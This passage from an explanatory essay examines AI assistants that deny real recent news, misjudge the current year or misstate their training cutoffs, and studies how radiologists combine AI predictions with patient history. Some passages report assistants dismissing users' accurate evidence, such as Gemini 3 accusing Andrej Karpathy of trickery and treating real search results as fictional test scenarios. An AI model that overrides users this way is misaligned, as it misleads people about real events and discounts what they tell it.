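ChatGPT's explanations of why the user was wrong have the same weakness as its denials. Machado had received the Sakharov Prize, so it was a plausible source of confusion. But a model with no information about the Nobel could have offered this explanation whether or not she had won, so it gave Earp no further reason to doubt the New York Times.

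Models can sometimes identify questions they lack the information to answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also asked their questions with search switched off, and included "not enough information" among the multiple-choice options. The models chose it for 43% to 77% of the news questions, but for at most 0.5% of the general-knowledge ones. Ordinary conversations don't include that option, and a question that assumes something happened seems to prompt the assistant to confirm or deny it.

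Developers can also train models to distinguish events they have no record of from events they couldn't have a record of. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) sets a fictional cutoff of December 2035 and uses questions about invented events on either side of it. The preferred answer is that there is no record of the event if it is dated 2030 to 2035, and that it falls after the cutoff and the model can't answer if it is dated 2036 or later. In both cases, training discourages confident, made-up answers. This works most easily when the question gives a date, which Wired's and Earp's questions did not.

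### How far a denial should move the listener

As with the outdated answer about Starmer, if an assistant didn't search, its denial of an event after its training cutoff is no evidence that the event didn't happen. The user may not know whether it searched.

Suppose a listener has read about the capture in a newspaper and is 95% confident that it happened. They think there is an even chance that the assistant searched. If it searched and the event is real, it will deny it only 2% of the time. In every other case, it will deny it 95% of the time. These figures are made up for illustration. In 20,000 such conversations, the results would be:

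| | Conversations | Denials |
|---|---|---|
| Event real, search ran | 9,500 | 190 |
| Event real, no search | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Event not real, search ran | 500 | 475 |
| Event not real, no search | 500 | 475 |
| Total | 20,000 | 10,165 |

The event in Venezuela is real in 9,215 of the 10,165 conversations with a denial, so the listener's credence should fall only from 95% to about 91%. The denial is stronger evidence that the assistant did not search, because it lowers the chance of a search from 50% to about 7%.

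If the user knew that the assistant had searched, the denial would be much stronger evidence against the event. The event is real in only 190 of the 665 denials that follow a search, so the user's credence that it happened should fall to about 29%. This makes it worth checking whether the assistant searched. Links to recent articles suggest that it did. If there are none, the user can ask it to search.

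The listener's other evidence also matters. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral photographs of Maduro in custody were fake, although the White House had confirmed the capture. Someone who had seen only one of these photographs might reasonably have been 50% confident that the story was true. With the same assumptions about the assistant, a denial would lower their confidence to about 34%. ChatGPT's suggestion that the user had seen misinformation might have been right about the photograph, though not about the capture.

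ChatGPT should also have treated the newspaper passage that Earp pasted in as evidence that Machado had won. Suppose that, on the information available before the award, she had a 2% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that a user would supply such a passage half the time if she had won, and one time in 200 if she hadn't, because of a newspaper error or an altered quotation. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.005, or 100, which raises the odds to about 2 to 1, so Machado had probably won even on these fairly suspicious assumptions. The lack of any record in the training data doesn't count against this, because the data ended before the award.

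### Assistants that accept false news

An assistant that believed whatever users said about recent events would avoid these errors but repeat false rumours, so it is also important to test how assistants handle false claims.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that they declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024. A year later, when they could search the web, they answered every question. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. If all the remaining answers avoided the false claim, the share of good answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Web access and a greater willingness to answer seem to have replaced many refusals with both correct and incorrect answers.

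The Full Fact test described earlier, published in August 2026, also covered false claims about wars and supposed royal fallings-out. Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, some of them after its fact-checks were online. This count alone doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through the programming interface, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT. The objection has some merit because an app can have its own instructions and search rules. For example, Amani and colleagues found that Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once in their apps but only one at a time through the programming interface. But such differences don't show that the app would have done better, and Wired and Earp both got their wrong answers from ChatGPT itself.

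Two days after Full Fact's article, NPR published a more favourable result. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so a user who checks a chatbot's answer against one may be relying on a less accurate source.

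Searching can also turn up inaccurate pages. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* summarises Wired's article but calls the capture of Maduro a "fabricated scenario" that Wired used to test the chatbots. An assistant that found this page could have cited it to support a false denial. A model may also fail to use the right page when it is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this problem with 225 facts that changed after the models' cutoffs.

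By late 2026, assistants were searching more often, and Amani and colleagues found the increase on all four platforms they studied. But some answers were still outdated. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. However, the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

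Such errors can be harder to notice than the denials in January. Earp had just read about Machado's prize and could easily see that ChatGPT's answer contradicted the news. A user who asks about their entitlement to a benefit and gets last year's rules may have nothing to compare the answer with.

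## Models that do not know what year it is

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model insisted that it was still 2024 and accused him of trickery when he tried to convince it otherwise. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at first, and it accepted the date and apologised once Karpathy switched on web search. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as describing "a massive case of temporal shock".

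The assistants that denied Maduro's capture lacked a piece of news, but Gemini 3 could have avoided its mistake about the date without any news. Google (2026) gives a training cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody can use a model before its training data end, so the year could not have been 2024.

Even before Karpathy mentioned the date, the model should have estimated that it was well after January, with the middle of 2025 or later as the best guess. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists 20 models, ten of which have a published cutoff. Companies released those ten between about two and thirteen months after their cutoffs, with a median of about five months, and people keep using models long after release.

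Search did not always end the confusion. In February 2026, a user who read summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning found that the model described real search results as satire, simulations or an imagined future, even when its instructions gave the current date. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar problem with editing. The writer gave the model a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, and its reasoning treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. An editor who thinks an article is fiction has little reason to check the facts in it, though some suspicion is defensible because developers do test models on invented scenarios.

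These reports describe an older model. Google released that model's successor on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

### Two ways to find a model's current year

Stanford researchers used two tasks, one based on grammar and one on direct questions, to study where a model's idea of the date comes from (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*).

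In the grammar task, the researchers give a model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and look at which word it predicts next. "Was" implies that 1960 is in the past, and "will" implies that it is in the future. For every year from 1950 to 2050, they compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They take the model's current year to be the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable.

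In the other task, the researchers ask for the year with ten different prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year, and average the answers.

In the grammar task, the year implied by 13 base models' use of tense differed from their training cutoffs by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.71 years. Eight of the 13 models gave a year that was too early, and one gave a year that was too late.

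Direct questions worked much less well on base models. The researchers tried them on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data run to 2023. The smaller version gave an average year of 2011, and its answers varied widely from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers, OLMo 2 gave 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the resulting model gave 2223. The year a model states therefore depends largely on the fine-tuning examples, whereas its use of tense comes from the much larger body of text it learned from earlier.

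This matters because developers usually tell an assistant the date in its instructions. The researchers gave a model the instruction "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The model was a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), which they had fine-tuned with a dated instruction. It stated the year it had been given in 94.6% of trials, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. For a version without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

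The 1.7% match rate makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, where an assistant usually has to account for a gap of only a year or two. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most twelve of the 351 target years. It matched about six. The instruction did shift the model's use of tense, but only by a few years.

The models were also small and open. The 13 base models have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, and those in a follow-up test have at most 27 billion. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year and used a tense that matched it for 53.3% of the targets. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family also always stated the right year, but matched the tense for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 27B did poorly on both measures, stating the right year 29.6% of the time and matching the tense for 25.6% of the targets. The study doesn't cover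 the leading commercial models, and these mixed results give little basis for guessing how those would do.

If commercial models have the same weakness, an assistant could correctly give the date as December 2026 and then write that the 2026 World Cup "will take place" in North America. A correct date at the top of an answer is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the answer is up to date.

### Cutoffs according to developers, models and tests

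A user needs to know a model's cutoff to put a date on its answers, but asking the model is a poor way to find out. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cutoffs that models reported with the dates developers published and with a test of the models' knowledge.

The test has 1,713 questions about events in the news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. The researchers chose questions that people could not reliably have answered before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to find dates after which the average score fell sharply. Some models had more than one such drop.

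| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

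Pęzik and colleagues list a developer's cutoff for 23 models. Seventeen models gave an earlier date than their developer did, and the other six gave the same date. One likely reason for the earlier dates is that most of the text about AI models in a model's training data describes older models. The fine-tuning examples may also contain an old date.

Users can draw the wrong conclusion from such answers. In May 2026, a user asked GPT-5.5 for its cutoff and got June 2024, as described in the forum post *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026). An unofficial listing by Sulat gives the cutoff as 1 December 2025. The user suspected that OpenAI was secretly passing requests to a different model. But models often give a date that is much too early without being swapped, so the answer was only weak evidence of a swap.

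The developers' dates are a better guide, though they can make a model's knowledge look more even than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited update. But the scores of more than a dozen models from different companies drop in February 2023, which points to a shared cause, perhaps in the questions or in the web pages that all the companies use.

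A user can't count on a model to decline questions about events it has no information on. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last drop, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the others wrong.

A model's knowledge of the last few months before its cutoff can be weak because people keep writing about events after they happen. Suppose people publish 100 pages about an event in the month it happens and 20 in each later month. The training data could include 560 pages about the event if it happened two years before the cutoff, but at most 100 if it happened in the final month. Collections of web pages also contain a great deal of old material. In one stage of OLMo 2's training, the data ran to 2023, but the year mentioned most often was 2010.

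The weak period for Claude Haiku 4.5 is five months long. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the model's training data runs to July 2025 but gives February 2025 as its reliable cutoff. Thin data may also explain why Gemini 3, whose cutoff was January 2025, insisted that the year was 2024, since very little of its training text would have come from 2025.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's current models have a June cutoff, so they are five to six months behind. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives a cutoff of 18 May for OpenAI's newest flagship, so it is six to seven months behind. In September, Jozefiak listed a cutoff of 1 February 2026 for Grok 4.6 and found no published cutoff for DeepSeek V4-Pro or Qwen3.8-Max. A newly released model can still have old data. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so it was already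 a year out of date.

### How to read "now", "latest" and "current"

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem with answering machines. Callers understand the recorded greeting "I am not here now", and it is usually true. But on David Kaplan's influential account of words such as "I", "here" and "now", it should always be false, because speakers are always where they are when they speak. Stefano Predelli proposes that "now" can refer to the time when the speaker expects someone to hear the message, rather than the time of the recording.

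An assistant's answer is also naturally read as being about the time when the user receives it. A user who asks in December who the current prime minister is wants to know about December, so "Keir Starmer" is a false answer if he has left office by then. But the assistant's evidence comes from months earlier. Unlike a person recording a greeting, who can foresee that they will be out when someone hears it, the journalists who called Starmer the prime minister in May were not predicting who would hold the office in December.

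The user therefore needs to separate what the answer means from what it is evidence for. The user can do this by replacing the time word with the model's cutoff and then asking how quickly that kind of fact changes. Suppose a user gets two sentences from Gemini 3 Pro in December 2026, with search switched off.

The first is "Google's latest model is Gemini 2.0 Flash." As a dated claim, it becomes "By January 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the training data contained little or nothing about a newer model." The original sentence is false in December 2026, since Google has released Gemini 4 Carbon, but the dated claim can still be true. If it is, the latest model must be Gemini 2.0 Flash or something newer, because later releases can't undo an earlier one. A claim about the current holder of an office doesn't narrow the answer this way, because the office can pass to anyone,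 including a previous holder.

The other sentence, "The world's current population is about 8.2 billion," becomes "Around the start of 2025, the world's population was about 8.2 billion." The population grows by slightly under 1% a year, so in December 2026 the figure is less than 2% too low, and the user can still rely on it for most purposes.

For subjects that few people write about, it is safer to assume that the assistant's information dates from several months before the cutoff than from the cutoff itself. If the assistant searched the web, the relevant date is when someone last updated the page it used. Words such as "recently", "next year" and "will" should also be read relative to the date of the information. An event that "will" happen in mid-2026 has probably already happened, unless the organisers cancelled or postponed it.

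### What the source would think if it knew the time

Restating an answer as a dated claim shows the user what the assistant's evidence supports, but the user may also want the assistant's judgment about today. Under the guru rule, a listener asks what the source would think if it had the listener's extra information. This rule deals with missing facts, such as the seeded clouds. Elga argues that losing track of time needs a separate correction, and illustrates it with someone waiting for a train.

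A passenger is 50% confident that the train will ever come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes without a watch, they can't tell whether the hour is up, so their confidence has fallen to, say, 40%.

One way to get this figure is to imagine six equally likely cases, with the train coming in three of them. Suppose the passenger's sense of time gives a one in three chance that the hour has passed. Then in one of the three cases where the train is coming, it would already have arrived, so the passenger can rule that case out. The train is still coming in two of the remaining five cases, or 40%.

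At the start of the wait, the passenger can predict this drop, but they should not lower their confidence to 40% yet, because the drop will come only from losing track of time. They should ask what they would believe after 55 minutes if they knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed. They would be 50% confident, because the train isn't due yet and its absence is not evidence either way.

Elga adds this to the guru rule. Leaving out a part that deals with people who have forgotten who they are, the amended rule for an advisor is:

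P(H | advisor has P' at time t') = P'(H | X and the time is t')

As before, P is the listener's credence, P' is the advisor's and X is the listener's extra information. The claim H must include a date, as in "Starmer is prime minister in December 2026". If H were "Starmer is prime minister now", the listener and the advisor could take "now" to mean different times.

In the Starmer example, an assistant that assumes it is May 2026 might be 98% confident that he is prime minister. If it learns that it is December, it should lower its confidence to the 74% worked out earlier, to allow for a possible handover since May. A user who has heard no news should also adopt the 74%, but a user who watched the handover can add that fact as X, which settles the question.

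The rule concerns what the source would think if the date were right, so the source doesn't have to believe the date. This may be why Gemini 3 usually gave reasonable answers even when its reasoning treated 2026 as a hypothetical. A source can reason well about a year it thinks is imaginary, as long as it treats the evidence as it would if the year were real. But if a model goes further and takes search results for part of a story, it has no reason to treat them as evidence about the world, because a story can contain any events its author likes.

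Putting the date in the prompt does part of what the rule requires. In *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling*, tanaikech (2025) asked Gemini for the date through its programming interface, and the model replied that it didn't know. It answered correctly once the developer added the date to its instructions. The date can also improve searches. An unofficial copy of Google's instructions for *Gemini 3 Pro* tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. It also includes the line "Remember it is 2025," which needs updating every January.

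But the date doesn't tell a model what has happened since its training, and the Stanford results show that a model can repeat the date correctly while its use of tense stays closer to its training data. It may also fail to work out what the date implies. A user can ask about the implications directly: "It is December 2026 and your training data end in May. How likely is it that Keir Starmer is still prime minister?" If the assistant can't search, a good answer would be close to 74%.

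## Radiologists who know the patient's history when the AI does not

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is likely to be pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer a greater concern. A radiologist with the patient's notes can take the cough into account, but an AI system that receives only the image can't.

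The listener who seeded the clouds also knew a relevant fact that the forecaster lacked. But the radiologist has also seen the X-ray, so the AI's prediction is partly based on evidence the radiologist has already used. This makes the prediction harder to combine with the radiologist's own view.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals manage this. They asked 227 radiologists to assess past patients, using 324 records from Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's history or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

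The predictions came from CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that estimates the probability of each of several conditions. Before starting, the radiologists learned that the model uses only the X-ray, looked at 50 example cases with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought it was. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Sixty-eight of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed a radiologist's view of a case. Thirty-three of them waited at least two weeks before assessing the same patient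 again, to limit the effect of memory.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a condition that the panel considered present had an error of 0.70. The average error was 0.22.

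Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Seeing the AI's predictions produced no significant improvement, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their probabilities did shift toward the AI's, narrowing the gap by 18%. Yet the best statistical combination of a radiologist's view and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

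The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the condition was absent. Radiologists who used the predictions correctly would not do worse with them in any of these groups, because they could always ignore the AI.

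### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. The second error is a form of correlation neglect, which means counting evidence twice when two opinions share it.

Suppose one in ten patients like this one has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The X-ray shows a patch that is four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, and the radiologist and the AI both get exactly this evidence from the image. Only the radiologist knows about the patient's cough, which is three times as likely with pneumonia as without it. Suppose also that, among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, the cough is no more common in those with a patch.

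| Evidence counted | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| X-ray | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| X-ray and cough | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| X-ray twice and cough | 48 to 9 | 84% |

The AI reports 31%. The radiologist, who has already used the X-ray and the cough, is at 57% and should stay there, because the AI's number adds no new information. The guru rule gives the same answer, since an AI that started at 31% and learned about the cough would also reach 57%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will multiply the odds by four again and reach 84%.

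The right answer is 57% only because the radiologist and the AI used the same evidence from the X-ray. If the AI had responded to a completely separate feature that was also four times as likely with pneumonia as without it, 84% would be correct. In real cases the evidence usually overlaps somewhat, and the radiologist can't tell how much from the 31% figure alone.

Ignoring the overlap can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist had judged the patch twelve times as likely with pneumonia as without it, and so put the probability of pneumonia at 80% after allowing for the cough. The AI's 31% suggests that the patch is less worrying than the radiologist thought, which is a reason to lower the estimate. But 31% is well above the 10% for a typical patient, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 94%.

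When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the prediction than without it, although using it correctly would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the prediction as independent would move the probability in the wrong direction, and there the AI increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it would move the probability in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it would move the probability in the right direction but could go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these changes nearly cancel out.

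The other error, giving the predictions too little weight, partly offsets the double counting. The researchers' best-fitting description of the average radiologist is:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

If the AI's evidence were independent, both weights should be 1. In the pneumonia example, the formula gives about 65%, which is much closer than 84% to the correct 57%. But the low weight applies equally when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, and then most of the benefit is lost.

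People also give too little weight to evidence from other people. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people drew balls from an urn. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. Distrust of machines therefore can't be the whole explanation, and only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate.

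An online fact-checking experiment points to overconfidence instead. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants classified statements as true or false with an AI's help. They responded to the AI's assessments about as strongly as they should have but put too much weight on their own information. This pattern differs from the radiologists' 0.26 and 0.88, so the cause may depend on the task.

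### When assistance is worse than either party alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much overlap makes double counting harmful. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a shared pool of equally informative clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The model measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let p₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, p₁ that of the person's clues, and p₂ that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

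person alone: 1 / (p₀ + p₁)

AI alone: 1 / (p₀ + p₂)

person with AI, ignoring overlap: 1 / T + 2λp₂ / T², where T = p₀ + p₁ + p₂

In the last line, 1 / T is the error that the person would have if none of the clues overlapped. The other term is the penalty for overlap. If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.500 alone. Together they do as follows:

| Overlap | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
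|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.433 | 0.420 |
| 67% | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 85% | 0.522 | 0.481 |

With 85% overlap, a person who ignores the overlap does worse with the AI's help than either the person or the AI does alone, but someone who allows for it still gains a little.

When the overlap is below half, the AI's help always improves the person's judgment, even if the person double counts. Above half, it helps only if the AI is good enough. The two together do worse than either would alone only when the overlap is higher still (above 75% when p₀ and p₁ are equal) and the AI is about as well informed as the person. If the AI is much weaker, the person would do better without its help but still does better than the AI. If the AI is much stronger, its help improves the person's judgment, but the person would do better to copy its answer.

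The person in this model gives the AI's estimate its full weight, which the radiologists did not do. If that weight falls to 0.26, the error with 85% overlap is about 0.491, slightly lower than when the person works alone. The model therefore describes people who readily accept what an AI system reports better than it describes sceptical specialists.

Overlap is also likely outside radiology. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced this tendency but didn't consistently remove it. An assistant's agreement should therefore raise a user's confidence less than agreement from an independent source would.

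AI advice can also do harm when nobody double counts. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) consider a perfectly rational decision-maker who can choose to gather more evidence after hearing the advice. A doctor might become confident enough to skip a test that would have led to a better treatment. Skipping it can be reasonable for the doctor, who saves time and money, but the patient gets a worse decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't lower the average quality of decisions when there are two possibilities, such as ill or well, but can when there are three. The radiology experiment couldn't test for this effect because the researchers controlled who saw the history, and the radiologists never had to decide whether to look for it.

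### The broken leg

Psychologists debated when to overrule a formula long before modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgment with predictions from statistical formulas. In his best-known example, which favours the clinician, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs, so a sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

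The broken leg overturns the prediction because it is such strong evidence. A 90% chance that the professor will go out is odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact makes him more likely to stay at home than go out only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out. A newly broken leg easily meets this threshold. Looking tired might be only 1.5 times as common among people who stay at home, which would lower the chance that he goes out only to 86%.

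People tend to treat too many facts as broken legs. Meehl reported in a 1996 preface to the book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of 136 studies had favoured the clinician over the formula. That evidence is indirect, because competing with a formula is different from seeing its result and deciding whether to depart from it. The fact-checking experiment is more direct. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

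A patient's history is rarely as decisive as a broken leg. In the pneumonia example, the cough raises the probability from 31% to 57%, which could easily change the treatment, but the radiologist still needs the X-ray evidence to reach 57%. The right response to most private facts is to adjust the AI's number according to how strong the fact is as evidence.

### One weight for every prediction

People often average their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

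Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas in an ordinary week. The manager guesses 120, for no particular reason, and settles on the midpoint, 110. The next week, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the manager knows that a festival is coming and correctly expects 200. The manager again settles on the midpoint, now 150. The manager moves too far from the algorithm in the ordinary week and not far enough in the festival week.

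Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

In one experiment, the researchers then told participants which kinds of information the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and errors fell by 25%. In another, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, and errors fell by 34%. Under that approach, the manager would accept 100 in the ordinary week and add 100 for the festival.

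The first remedy has limits, because the radiologists knew that their AI used only the X-ray and still did badly at combining its predictions with their own judgment. A list of inputs shows a shop manager that the algorithm has no information about the festival, and shows a radiologist that the AI lacks the patient's history. But it doesn't show the radiologist how much the AI's reading of the image duplicates their own.

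*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, rather than asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error. The manager's unfounded guess of 120, for instance, would not enter the calculation.

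A radiologist could answer the same kind of question by estimating how much more likely the patient's cough is with pneumonia than without it. If the estimate is three times, the AI's odds of 4 to 9 become 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. This avoids counting the X-ray twice, but it leaves out the radiologist's own reading of the image, which might have caught something the AI missed. The method is still worth using for a radiologist whose reading adds little to the AI's.

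### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues instead propose not combining the two views in most cases. The AI makes a prediction for every patient, and that prediction stands if the AI is confident. Otherwise, a radiologist usually decides without seeing the prediction.

The best division of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how costly it is to miss a condition. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's reading costs about $10. As the cost of a missed diagnosis rises, the share of cases that involve a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those the radiologist works alone. The most accurate version of the policy makes better decisions than radiologists reading every case unaided, and it saves $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case. If radiologists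 combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

A doctor can apply a rule of this kind before the right answer is known, because the AI's confidence is available in advance, although the hospital still needs past results to decide how much confidence is enough. Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to rely on for the next patient.

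The fact-checking experiment supports part of the proposal. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used one round of the experiment to design several policies and another to test them. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining cases made no detectable difference. But when people had to decide every case, they were significantly more accurate if they saw the AI's assessment. An organisation that requires human decisions therefore shouldn't assume that hiding the AI's assessment is best.

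The same researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced the 2024 model in their experiment, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This result probably doesn't carry over to radiology. Fact-checkers rarely have private information about a public statement, whereas a better image-reading model still wouldn't have information about the patient's cough.

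The main weakness of the radiology proposal is that it assigns cases according to the AI's prediction alone, so when the AI is confident, nobody considers the history. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a serious condition at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, but the patient's notes contain a fact that is 20 times as likely with the condition as without it. The correct probability is about 51%, yet under the proposal the patient could go home without a radiologist reading the notes. Such patients may be rare. When the AI gave a probability below 20%, its predictions alone were more accurate on average than those of radiologists who could see the AI's predictions. But Meehl's example is about these cases, and a hospital could catch many of them by sending any patient with an alarming history to a radiologist, whatever the AI predicts.

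The evidence also has limits that affect how widely the proposal should apply. The radiologists had little time to learn this AI's strengths and weaknesses, and training might improve how they use it. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to generative AI. CheXpert gives only a probability, whereas a radiologist could tell an AI assistant about the cough and ask it to reconsider.

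## Patients and other users who tell the assistant what it lacks

A patient can tell an AI assistant about a cough as easily as a radiologist can. In principle, this closes the gap between what the patient and the assistant know, because the assistant can apply its medical knowledge to the facts the patient supplies. In practice, patients leave out important facts. They also add opinions, which can change the assistant's answer without giving it new evidence.

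### Patients who describe part of the problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 UK adults could use a model to decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed where the best course of action fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

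Each participant read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

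When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming a condition.

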